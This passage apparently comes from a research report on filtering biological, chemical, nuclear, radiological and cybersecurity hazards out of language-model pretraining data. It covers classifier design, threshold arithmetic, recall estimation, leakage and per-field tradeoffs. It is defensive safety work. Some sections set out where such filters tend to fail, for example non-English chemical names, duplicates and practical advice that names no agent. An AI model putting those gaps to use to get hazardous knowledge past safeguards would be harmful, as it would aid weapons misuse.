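The probe also needs the text on both sides of a token, since the word that determines the meaning of "virus" may come later in the sentence. An ordinary language model uses only the preceding text. The researchers therefore trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and gave the probe the activations of both. With 61 million parameters each, the pair reached an F1 score of 0.880 on the test set. A probe on ModernBERT-Large, which is more than three times the size of the pair, reached 0.812. The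 researchers' final version, which they describe as a 224-million-parameter model, reached 0.894.

To build Privacy Filter, a detector for personal data, OpenAI (2026) pretrained an ordinary language model, then replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that assigns labels. It also changed the model's attention so that each token could draw on nearby text before and after it. A hazard filter could use the same design.

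The score of 0.894 measures agreement with the autoencoder's noisy labels, so it is only a rough guide to the true error rate. The test documents came from the web corpus that the team later filtered. When the team used several of its classifiers as filters, each set to remove 20% of tokens, those with higher F1 scores filtered better. That did not happen with Chen and colleagues' judge. The two studies differed in several ways, but a plausible reason for the different results is that this team tested its classifiers on the kind of text they would filter.

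It is less clear whether the labelling method would work for weapons, because a small model's autoencoder may lack suitable features. As a substitute that needs no autoencoder, Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, gave each token its text's label, and trained a probe on those labels. The probe was only slightly worse than the autoencoder-based method at identifying medical tokens, presumably because harmless words appear in text with either label and the probe learns to discount them.

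### What happens to a flagged token

After finding the tokens, the developer can mask their loss or replace them. For example, the filter might flag "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and called the doctor".

Loss masking leaves the phrase in the text, but the training algorithm ignores the model's predictions of those three words, so the model isn't directly trained to produce them. The words are still part of the input when the model learns to predict "and called the doctor", so it can still learn something about what tends to follow a catheter. Replacement, which Rathi and Radford call removal, swaps each flagged token for a placeholder and ignores the loss there as well. This keeps the phrase out of the model's input, but the model has to learn from a sentence with missing words.

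Loss masking leaves hazardous words in the context, where they may still affect what the model learns. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which words were swapped for wrong ones in a predictable way. The wrong words did more damage as context for later predictions than as prediction targets. Hazardous words are correct words on an unwanted subject, so the result may not carry over. But Rathi and Radford have a similar concern, that masking could let the model build up some understanding of tokens it sees but never has to predict.

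### Detecting influence instead of subject matter

Most of these detectors look for text about a hazardous subject, but the developer wants to remove text that makes the model more capable in that subject. Rathi and Radford point out that the two can differ. Some text on the subject teaches the model very little, and some text that never mentions it may make the model more capable.

Data attribution tries to measure the effect directly by estimating how much each piece of training data changed a model's performance on a chosen test. *Bergson* (2026) presents an open-source library for this and includes a biosecurity trial. The team fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the WMDP papers. They then estimated which tokens had raised the model's score on WMDP biology questions and which had lowered it.

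A classifier trained on labels like these could detect influential text wherever it appears. The trial shows how to produce such labels, but the team did not use them to filter a pretraining corpus. This approach would also make the filter depend even more on the benchmark.

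## Setting the threshold between missed hazards and lost harmless text

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more hazardous text but also discards more harmless text. In a large corpus, small changes in a detector's error rates can affect millions of documents.

### What a filter leaves in and what it throws out

Suppose a corpus has N documents, a share π of them hazardous, and a filter has recall r and false positive rate f. Then:

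hazardous documents left = N × π × (1 − r)

harmless documents removed = N × (1 − π) × f

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

A corpus of one billion documents in which 1 in 10,000 is hazardous contains 100,000 hazardous documents. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would remove 95,000 of them and miss 5,000. It would also remove 1% of the harmless documents, about 10 million. Its precision would be 0.94%, so more than 99 of every 100 documents it removed would be harmless.

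A second detector can check what the first one flagged. Suppose it has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. The developer could remove a document only when both detectors flag it, or run both over the whole corpus and remove whatever either one flags:

| Rule | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
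| First detector alone | 5,000 | about 10 million | 0.94% |
| Both must flag | 9,750 | about 500,000 | 15% |
| Either may flag | 250 | about 59 million | 0.17% |

Requiring both flags keeps about 9.5 million additional harmless documents but lets through 4,750 additional hazardous ones, a ratio of about 2,000 to 1. That may be a good tradeoff for routine laboratory methods but a bad one for the most dangerous production details.

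Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. A harmless paper on vaccine production that sets off a keyword list may also set off a classifier, so a second stage usually saves less harmless text than the table suggests. In the example, the second stage confirms only 6% of what the first flagged, but O'Brien and colleagues' classifier confirmed about 53% of the annealing documents that their blocklist had flagged, probably because its threshold was very low and the annealing data contained a lot of science. Shared misses are less of a problem. If the second detector mostly misses documents that the first also missed, it lets few extra ones through, and the leakage is between 5,000 and 9,750.

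Precision also depends on where the text comes from. If 1 in 1,000 documents in a science-heavy annealing set were hazardous, the first detector's precision there would be 8.7%, nine times as high as on the whole corpus. This is a reason to set thresholds separately for each source.

### The losses fall on neighbouring fields

False positives are concentrated in fields close to the hazard, so a filter that removes little harmless text overall can still remove much of one field. For example, a filter might wrongly remove 10 million documents from a corpus of a billion, which is only 1%. If 8 million of those came from the corpus's 20 million documents of ordinary biology, the model would lose 40% of that material.

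The false positive rate of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist differed widely between types of text. On their test set without web text, the blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision. About 43% of the documents in that set were hazardous, so these figures imply a false positive rate of about 53%. Most of the harmless documents were general biology papers or rewrites of them. On the web pretraining data, the blocklist flagged 8.4% of all documents, so its false positive rate there was at most about 8.4%. A single rate for the whole corpus would hide this difference.

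Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied their threshold. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, so they compared their filters on those subjects. With their preferred filter, they saw no clear harm to chemistry and biology, prose, code or general knowledge at the thresholds they tried, while the mathematics results were noisy. At the cautious threshold they chose, no harmless test showed a significant drop, and accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

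### Turning priorities into a number

A developer could start by deciding how many harmless documents it would give up to remove one hazardous document. Call that number k. If a document has probability p of being hazardous, removing it is worthwhile when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

With k at 99, the developer should remove anything with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous.

This rule requires true probabilities, but a classifier's scores can be far from them. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, while Chen and colleagues used 0.939. If both scores were probabilities, the first team would be willing to lose 94 harmless documents to remove one hazardous one, and the second would lose a harmless document only if doing so removed at least 15 hazardous ones. The teams' priorities probably did not differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so it is more likely that the scores mean different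 things. For example, about a third of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' classifier training set were hazardous. A classifier trained on such a mixture tends to score web text too high, because hazards are much rarer there.

The threshold is therefore a poor measure of how strict a filter is. The share of text removed is a better one, and Rathi and Radford used it to set their thresholds when they compared stricter and looser filters. The filter's recall on the real corpus would be the most useful measure, but it is also the hardest to obtain.

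### Estimating recall when hazards are rare

Experts can look for missed hazards by reading a random sample of the documents that the filter kept, but they are likely to find none when hazardous documents are rare. In the one-stage example, the filter keeps about 990 million documents, of which 5,000 are hazardous, or about 1 in 198,000. Experts who read 10,000 of the kept documents would have a 95% chance of finding no hazardous ones.

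Finding no hazards in a sample of the documents the filter kept would be only weak evidence that it missed few. By a standard rule of thumb, if a sample of n documents contains no hazards, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). For a sample of 10,000, that means up to 297,000 hazardous documents could remain among those the filter kept. Since the filter caught 95,000, its recall could be as low as 24%. To show that no more than 5,000 remained, the experts would have to read about 594,000 documents and find no hazards.

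Readers' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they wrongly labeled 1 in 1,000 harmless documents as hazardous, the estimate would include almost a million harmless documents. Someone else therefore needs to check every document they label hazardous.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the experts' time. The developer sorts the documents by score, samples most heavily just below the threshold, and scales up the result from each group:

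estimated hazards left = sum over groups of (documents in the group × share of its sample found hazardous)

Suppose a million documents scored just below the threshold, and experts find 20 hazardous ones in a sample of 5,000. The million probably include about 4,000 hazardous documents. But if the experts also read 5,000 of the remaining 989 million documents and find no hazardous ones, the remainder could still include almost 600,000. Stratified sampling therefore estimates the number of hazards just below the threshold much better than the number that the detector scored as clearly harmless, such as text in a language it wasn't trained on.

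Because hazardous documents are rare, developers can plant some in the corpus to estimate recall. Experts prepare hazardous documents that the detector has never seen. The developer runs them through the filter with the rest of the corpus, counts how many it catches, and then has to remove any that remain before training. If the filter catches 285 of 300, the estimated recall is 95%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to documents like the planted ones. Chen and colleagues' judge did best on synthetic documents but did not improve the filter on real text, so a good planted set needs to include old scans, forum posts, translations and long documents with one relevant page, and recall should be reported separately for each kind.

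The third approach compares two detectors, in the way that ecologists estimate an animal population by catching and marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If detector A finds a hazardous documents, detector B finds b, and m of them are the same, then:

estimated total = a × b ÷ m

estimated recall of A = m ÷ b

Suppose experts confirm 95,000 hazardous documents from A and 60,000 from B, with 57,000 in common. The estimated total is 100,000, and A's estimated recall is 95%. This estimate is accurate only if the documents B finds are a fair sample of all the hazardous ones. If there were another 20,000 hazardous documents that neither detector could recognise, the three counts would be the same, but A's true recall would be 79%. The detectors should therefore work as differently as possible, for example a keyword list and a holdout-loss comparison. Two classifiers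 trained on the same labels would miss many of the same documents, so the overlap would overstate the recall of both.

No single method covers all of these gaps. Planted documents can reveal a blind spot only if someone thinks to plant that kind of document. Comparing detectors can reveal blind spots that nobody thought of, if at least one detector flags the documents that the others miss.

### What happens when researchers vary the threshold

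A developer can also measure how each threshold affects a model, without estimating recall. In a threshold sweep, researchers filter the corpus at several thresholds, train a separate model on each version and compare the models. Rathi and Radford did this with models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical papers, which should be high if the filter works, and on biology papers, which should stay low.

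Token filtering beat document filtering across the sweep. At the same loss on medicine, models trained on token-filtered text had a lower loss on biology. Much of this difference arises because documents mix medical and non-medical text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical, so removing them discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text. The token classifier found no medical tokens in only about 23% of documents, so at least 59% of all documents contained some and still passed the document filter.

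Weapons text is far rarer than medical text, so the best percentage of text to remove would be much lower than in this sweep. The advantage of token filtering may also differ, depending on how often hazardous details appear in documents that are mostly about something else.

For most of their other experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 gives equal weight to a missed item and a wrongly removed one, which made the comparison between methods fair. A developer worried about weapons would probably give more weight to misses.

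Rathi and Radford also tested deliberately overaggressive filters. Such a filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much, but not all, of the related harmless text. A large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but has almost nothing from which to learn medicine. As models grew, up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters brought the results closer to the ideal combination of poor performance on medicine and good general performance. But they also made the models worse at everything for a given amount of compute. Rathi and Radford present this approach as a way to filter well with a bad classifier, for developers who have the resources to scale up.

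That remedy also assumes there is enough harmless text left. Chen and colleagues built their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data. Both choices make the comparison fair by giving the models the same amount of training. But a developer that already uses all the good text it can find can't replace what it filters out, so these comparisons understate what it would lose.

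In at least one case, removing more text had no measurable benefit. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as their weak one. On the 868 biology questions hardest to answer by guessing from the options, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7% and the weakly filtered model 33.9%. The difference between the two filtered models is well within sampling error. Both filters treated the much larger pretraining dataset identically, which probably explains most of the similarity.

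A developer may also want more than one threshold for the same score. *DETER* (2026) describes suppression, which trains the model against text from the target domain during pretraining. *DETER* removed 20% of the corpus's tokens from ordinary training but used only the highest-scoring documents, 5% of the tokens, for suppression, on the reasoning that the text most useful for suppression need not be the text a filter should remove. Filtering out a doubtful document does little harm, but training the model against it could do more.

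### What wrong labels do to a filter

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier errors by adding more of them. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped its decisions at random with probability q, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, which gives this error rate:

error rate = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − q) − 0.11 × q

Flipping 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%. In experiments that trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise, a small increase in a low error rate made the filter much less effective, while further errors mattered less once the rate was high. Improving a classifier from good to very good may therefore be worth more than improving one from poor to mediocre.

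Random flips are somewhat artificial because they scatter leaked words thinly across all of medicine, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of text every time. If it missed every document about one technique, its overall error rate could be very low and the trained model could still learn that technique completely. The average error rate of a hazard filter therefore matters less than whether its errors cluster on something dangerous.

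A stronger classifier can sometimes correct errors in its own training labels. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and trained classifiers based on a 224-million-parameter model on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified whole documents. This favours token filtering in fields where expert labels are scarce, although the experiment covered only medicine.

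### How much leakage a developer can accept

A filter has no effect on the hazardous text it misses, so the model learns from it as it would from any other text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model learns from target-domain text that the labels missed. They trained ordinary models on harmless text plus increasing amounts of target text and recorded each model's loss in the target domain. By comparing another model's loss with these results, they could estimate how much target text it had, in effect, learned from. They divided that amount by the amount the labels missed to get the leakage rate, which is 1 for filtering by definition. Their own method, which confines what the model learns from labelled target text to removable parameters, kept the rate below 0.02 in a 64-million-parameter model, even when the labels missed up to 40% of the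 target text.

Roland and colleagues tested what a filter with very low recall does. They hid half of the labels in the training data of 400-million-parameter models and tried to remove four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, so it removed only half of each domain. About 10 million tokens of each remained, little more than 0.1% of the corpus. The filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed domains, equivalent to 85% of the unfiltered model's training. (Their modular method reached 0.60 with the same missing labels.)

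Even with perfect labels, what the model learned from general text would have kept the ratio well above 0. A related method that keeps the removed domains out of the shared part of the model had a ratio of 0.61 in a single run at 200 million parameters. If a filter with perfect labels would also have reached about 0.6, then missing half of the text undid more than half of the filter's effect. This estimate is rough because it compares different methods and model sizes, but it fits the usual pattern of diminishing returns, in which a model learns more from the first documents on a subject than from later ones.

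Leakage early in training can also do lasting damage. When Rathi and Radford turned the filter on only after the first 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective than a filter that ran throughout. The model retained much of what it had learned, even though the filter removed all flagged medical text from then on.

These experiments left in 40% or 50% of the target text, while the filter in the worked example missed 5%. To judge a leak of that size, it helps to count facts instead of documents. If a fact appears in n hazardous documents and the filter catches each of them independently with 95% probability, the chance that the model sees the fact at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

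| Documents containing the fact | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% |

One exposure may not be enough for a model to learn a fact. If it took ten, the fact would have to appear in about 200 documents before a filter with 95% recall let ten through on average. The number of exposures needed probably varies with the model's size and with how clearly the text states the fact. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few leaked samples. Even so, the calculation suggests that filtering works best on rare knowledge. The same filter would usually remove every trace of a detail that appears in two or three papers, but almost never of one that appears in hundreds.

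Duplicates change this calculation because a detector gives identical copies the same score. If 50 different documents state a fact, the filter will let through two or three on average. If the 50 documents are copies of one text, the filter will usually catch them all, but 5% of the time it will miss them all, and the model will train on the text 50 times. Removing duplicates before filtering reduces that to a single exposure, and O'Brien and colleagues used a deduplicated web corpus. Deduplication may still miss paraphrases and translations, and each extra training pass over the data repeats any text the filter missed.

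Replacement text can also add to the leakage. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text their weak filter removed with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science roughly constant. In the worked example, 1 in 2,000 of the documents that the second stage clears is hazardous, five times the rate in the unfiltered corpus. A developer who needs to replace lost biology text would do better to take it from sources that experts have already checked, such as introductory textbooks.

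## Filtering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear text

A filter discards more of a field's harmless text when the hazardous text closely resembles the ordinary literature, and the degree of resemblance differs between fields. Governments keep control lists for all four CBRN fields, but they wrote most of these lists to regulate materials and equipment. Developers can use the names on the lists in a filter, but they still need rules for deciding which text about a listed item would help someone misuse it.

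### Biology

Most sensitive biological text is probably in research papers, especially their methods sections and supplementary files. Some is in theses, patents, protocol collections, laboratory forums and government reports on past weapons programmes.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, chose their six biology topics by following the stages of a weapons project, from the first idea to building and testing an agent. Every topic also has legitimate users:

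| WMDP biology topic | Legitimate work that relies on similar text |
|---|---|
| Dual-use virology | Diagnosing and treating viral disease |
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism | History, arms control, emergency planning |
| Reverse genetics | Producing vaccine strains, basic research on viruses |
| Enhanced pandemic pathogens | Monitoring circulating viruses for dangerous mutations |
| Viral vectors | Gene therapy, some vaccines |
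| Wider access to these techniques | Closing gaps in the screening of DNA orders |

Li and colleagues focused on agents that spread from person to person, so a filter modelled on their benchmark could miss text about lethal agents that don't. They accept that viral vectors have large medical benefits, but argue that the general public gains little from easy access to details about them. This argument is harder to defend for a general-purpose model, whose users include medical students and gene-therapy companies.

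Lee and colleagues measured how closely ordinary virology questions resemble the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark. They recorded a language model's internal activity on each question, reduced it to two dimensions and drew a boundary around 90% of the WMDP biology questions. The boundary also enclosed 43% of the questions from an ordinary virology exam. Reducing the activity to two dimensions discards a lot of information, so a good classifier could separate the two groups better. But a filter that relied on general resemblance would remove a large part of virology.

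An unlearning experiment shows the same risk. When Li and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn biology and cybersecurity text, its score on college biology barely changed, but its virology score fell from 52% to 23%, about the level of guessing. Filtering works differently but would probably also damage knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues' main test of harmless biology could not have detected this damage, because they left out virology and medical genomics, which overlap too much with WMDP.

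Their blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine" and three variants of a virus common in gene therapy. Most of the documents their weaker filter removed were scientific papers or web pages, and the random samples of what it removed also contain a lot of ordinary medicine. One of the two sampled papers is about whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel illness, and the other describes a search for blood markers in people with hepatitis B. The remaining samples include a report on lung-transplant rejection, an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, a question about a common error in single-cell sequencing, and a synthetic text on protein levels in prostate cancer.

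None of these documents would bring anyone closer to a weapon. Some still count as correct removals under O'Brien and colleagues' broader standard, which covers knowledge related to WMDP. The samples are too small to estimate an error rate, but they suggest the filter flags text about infectious disease in general, and sometimes text about any molecular medicine.

The filter's mistakes with non-technical writing about COVID-19 may be partly due to Llama's labelling instructions, which were to lean towards the hazardous label for technical text about COVID. The classifier may have learned to treat the subject as a sign of hazardous text, whether or not the text was technical. A higher threshold would probably have avoided some of these mistakes. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105, the same two-stage filter removed 2.0% of the annealing documents instead of 5.0%.

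Official lists could make a biological filter more precise. The Australia Group, through which more than 40 governments coordinate export controls, publishes lists of pathogens and toxins. The United States has a list of "select agents", which laboratories must register to hold. A listed name is weak evidence by itself that a text is hazardous, because doctors and journalists write about the same organisms. US policy on dual-use research has therefore combined a list of agents with a list of experiment types, such as experiments that make an agent more transmissible.

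A filter could copy this structure and flag a document only if it concerns a listed agent and describes a listed type of work. This rule would keep every sampled document described above, but it would miss a dangerous technique demonstrated on a harmless relative of a listed agent, as well as any agent too new to be on the list.

Written protocols are easier to detect than the practical knowledge that makes them work. A protocol for a listed virus usually names the virus and lists the materials and steps. Advice on why cells are dying or why a yield is low may not mention a pathogen. Such advice appears in theses, forum answers and comments on protocols.

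Li and colleagues included some troubleshooting questions in their benchmark. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing could ease the equipment and reagent constraints that some consider the real bottleneck, leaving knowledge as a more important obstacle. Even so, a filter can remove only the practical advice that is specific to a dangerous agent.

### Chemistry

Sensitive chemical text appears in older journal articles, patents, theses, government reports, and amateur manuals and forums. It shares most of its vocabulary with toxicology, pesticide research and drug synthesis. Toxicologists study how nerve agents work so that doctors can treat poisoning. Some pesticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, and pharmaceutical chemists use many of the same types of reaction as people who make chemical weapons.

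Chemistry has the most useful official list of the four fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules:

| Schedule | What it contains | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons and their closest precursors, with few or no peaceful uses | The text concerns weapons, though it is often news, history or medicine |
| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial uses | Little without context |
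| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, including some former weapons | Almost nothing, because most mentions are industrial |

A filter that searches only for the names listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules would miss many of the chemicals they cover, because some entries cover whole families of compounds with a common structure and do not name most members. The schedules are also narrower than the treaty's ban. The treaty counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, and a filter cannot determine that intention from a description of a reaction. The treaty does not cover explosives, although Li and colleagues include them in their chemistry benchmark.

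For *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion tokens of the training data for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, and searched for 17 chemical names linked to weapons or explosives. They found about 3.0 million hits in English and 1.5 million in seven other European languages. The counts were exceptionally high for chemicals with everyday uses, and most of those mentions probably have nothing to do with weapons. A blocklist containing these names would remove a great deal of text about ordinary chemistry.

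The search also found many rare names in languages other than English, including some that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues link unequivocally to making chemical weapons. A filter that works only in English would leave text containing these names in the corpus. Building the index took less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the models, so a developer could check how often each term occurs, and in which languages, before adding it to a blocklist.

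Removing all the weapons text might not be enough, because knowledge of chemical reactions generalises easily. Chemists learn types of reaction that each make the same kind of change to many different molecules. A model that has learned these types from papers on drugs and pesticides may be able to suggest how to make a compound it has never read about.

Knowledge of particular pathogens is harder to reconstruct. Whether a mutation helps a virus spread depends on biological details that researchers usually have to discover by experiment, so a model that never saw the results would often have to guess. The difference is one of degree, because a model can make some good guesses about mutations from general virology, and chemistry also has practical details that no general rule predicts.

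Li and colleagues measured chemical knowledge but did not try to make models unlearn it. They were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to the models' general abilities, and filtering would involve the same tradeoff.

A chemistry filter could remove less of the text that legitimate users need by concentrating on stages of a weapons project other than synthesis and purification. Li and colleagues divide the work into obtaining materials, making the chemical, purifying and checking it, transporting it and deploying it. Drug companies need text on synthesis and purification, but very few legitimate users need advice on getting around purchasing controls or avoiding detection. Some text on deployment also has legitimate uses, since emergency planners study how toxic gases spread.

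### Nuclear and radiological material

Secrecy has kept much of the most dangerous nuclear text off the web. US law, for example, treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. The sensitive text that is on the web is scattered across declassified reports, technical histories, patents, theses and enthusiasts' forums.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls on nuclear goods, publishes detailed lists of materials, equipment and related technology. A developer can use these lists to see which subjects governments worry about. But the group's technology controls exempt information in the public domain, so a developer can't use them to identify which published documents are dangerous.

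Deciding which nuclear and radiological text to filter requires people with security clearances. A physicist without clearance may not know which published details are accurate, or why a routine engineering note matters. A colleague with clearance may know, but often cannot explain a label, because confirming a published detail could reveal a secret. Biology and chemistry are easier in this respect. Li and colleagues had two additional experts check every biology and chemistry question in their benchmark for sensitive information, then had the benchmark reviewed for compliance with US export controls. Academics and consultants could do this work. The benchmark does not cover nuclear or radiological topics.

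Anthropic obtained nuclear expertise by partnering with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude, Anthropic's language model, in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of indicators for distinguishing conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

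The company built a classifier from the indicators and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. This arrangement protected both the agency's secrets and the users' data.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier with a true false positive rate of almost 4% could plausibly flag none of them. In real use, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

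This classifier screens conversations, where a series of questions can reveal what a user is trying to do. A technical report in training data gives no sign of who will read it, so a training filter would need indicators written for documents, and tests on real reports, patents and news articles. The government could still supply the indicators it can release and check the labels. A training filter could also repeat the classifier's typical mistake of flagging text just because it is about nuclear weapons, which would remove a lot of news, history and writing on arms control. It is also likely to miss some hazardous text, since an engineering paper on a sensitive component may never mention weapons.

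Any nuclear filter has to leave text on reactor physics and nuclear medicine in the training data. Power-plant operators need to understand how chain reactions behave, and engineers who handle nuclear fuel need to know how to prevent accidental ones. Reactor physics also applies to bombs, so the filter would have to target particular design details.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The main obstacle for an attacker is probably obtaining a strong enough source, which no filter can affect. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks radioactive sources in five categories of danger to help governments decide which need the strictest controls. Hospitals and industry use many of these sources, and most text about them covers shielding, transport, treatment and accidents. A filter that flagged every mention of a dangerous source would mainly remove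 safety advice. A more reasonable filter could target plans for using a source to harm people, or ways of stealing one, but there may be little such text.

### Where filtering has the most to offer

Filtering is most promising for knowledge that is rare, comes from experiments and is difficult to work out from related science. Research on enhancing particular pathogens fits this description best. Specialists can recognise it, and a filter more selective than those tried so far could remove the specific findings from the training data while keeping most of virology.

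Details of nuclear weapons design are also rare and specific. Secrecy already keeps much of this information out of training data, so filtering probably adds less benefit, and a developer needs a government's help to obtain it. Filtering chemistry text looks less promising because a model may be able to reconstruct a removed synthesis from ordinary reactions, though text on evading controls would still be worth removing. Filtering radiological text looks least promising because the knowledge is closely tied to safety and radioactive material is harder to get than the information.

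Researchers have published separate filtering experiments for biology, but not yet for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons text. Chen and colleagues filtered text on all four kinds of weapon together, and their WMDP results do not separate biology from chemistry. Roland and colleagues tried to keep nuclear physics out of a model, but they treated it as an academic subject, and a weapons filter would have to leave most of that subject in.

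The biology results may not apply to chemical, radiological or nuclear text. When Li and colleagues used unlearning to remove biology knowledge from a model, its biology score fell by 36 percentage points but its chemistry score fell by less than 4.

Researchers could use harmless chemicals to test whether a model can work out syntheses that were filtered from its training data. They could remove all text about one family of dyes from a corpus, train a model on what remains, including the rest of organic chemistry, and ask it how to make those dyes. If it answered nearly as well as a model trained on the full corpus, then removing descriptions of how to make chemical weapons would probably do little to stop a model from working out the chemistry.

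## Filtering cybersecurity text when attack and defence share the same knowledge

Cybersecurity is probably the hardest field to filter, because attackers and defenders study the same flaws in the same software. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. Attackers write code that takes advantage of a flaw (an exploit), and defenders write code that removes it (a patch). Both must first understand how the program fails. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Hacking is a likely example of such a capability.

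### What a filter could remove

Defenders publish much of the text that attackers learn from. Administrators use vulnerability reports to learn when they need to update their software. Malware analyses describe how a malicious program spread and hid, so that others can detect it. In capture-the-flag competitions, participants break into deliberately flawed programs, and many publish write-ups of how they did it. Students use these write-ups to train for security jobs, and criminals can use them too.

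A developer could remove text that is close to an actual attack, such as working exploits, malware source code, and operational guides that explain, for example, how to stay unnoticed inside a company's network. Most programmers would not notice the loss, but penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, would. Developers are unlikely to remove guides to secure coding, documentation of network protocols or explanations of debugging. Yet someone who knows how a protocol should behave and can trace why a program crashes already has much of the skill needed to find vulnerabilities.

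A model can make up for missing knowledge more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. If it has access to a computer, it can run an attack, read the error message and try again within seconds, while a failed virology experiment can waste weeks. Specific facts about vulnerabilities also go out of date. An exploit is nearly useless once everyone has patched the flaw, and next year's flaws are not in any corpus yet. Attackers therefore benefit most from a model that can handle unfamiliar software, and models learn much of that skill from ordinary code.

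### A published vulnerability and its patch

Take an invented program that opens image files. Each file states the size of its picture, and the program relies on that number when it copies the picture into memory. A file with a false size can make the program overwrite neighbouring memory, which crashes it and might let an attacker take control. A researcher reports the flaw, and the maintainers publish a patch that checks the size before copying. Several texts about the flaw soon appear online:

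| Text | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice listing the affected versions | Tells them whether to update | Tells them who is still exposed | Keep |
| The patch | Removes the flaw and shows how to avoid similar ones | Shows where the flaw was | Keep |
| Test file that crashes the old version | Confirms that the patch works | Gives a starting point for an exploit | Keep, since it is part of the project's ordinary tests |
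| Explanation of the cause | Helps them find similar flaws | Helps them find similar flaws | Keep in most cases |
| Working exploit | Lets penetration testers check a system | Provides a ready-made attack | Remove |
| Guide to using the exploit unnoticed | Helps a little with detection | Helps with the rest of the attack | Remove |

A filter that followed these rules would leave the old code and the new code in the corpus, and a capable model could compare the two to find the flaw. Removing the patch as well would make this harder, but patches make up a large part of any software project's history, and a model that had never seen one would probably be worse at fixing code. Using the flaw to take control of a computer requires further, more specialised work, which the two removed texts would have helped with. A cyber filter is therefore likely to limit exploitation more than the discovery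 of flaws.

Even the removable texts can be hard to detect. Exploits consist mostly of ordinary programming commands, and security tools contain pieces of attack code for legitimate reasons. Filtering individual tokens is also awkward, because replacing part of a program with placeholders trains the model on broken code. Masking the loss on those tokens would avoid this but leave the attack code in the model's input.

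### Experiments so far

Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues filtered cybersecurity text. The closest experiment is by Roland and colleagues, who tried to keep four domains, including cybersecurity, out of a model, both by filtering and with their modular method, GRAM.

They defined the domain as papers from three sections of the repository arXiv: cryptography and security, networking, and operating systems. These papers made up 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text for their 800-million-parameter models. The rest included 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages and 2.4 billion tokens of code in mainstream programming languages.

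Filtering did little damage to general performance. Across five filtered models, each trained with at most one of the four domains, the average compute ratio on general text was 0.99. A smaller test at 400 million parameters suggests somewhat more damage. A model filtered with perfect labels, and trained on none of the four domains, had a ratio of 0.92, while a model whose filter missed half of the target text had a ratio of 0.99. Roland and colleagues think the leaked text helped the second model with general text, but the result does not show how much of that help came from cybersecurity text.

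Their main results for removal are also averages over the removed domains, so the result for cybersecurity alone could be much better or worse.

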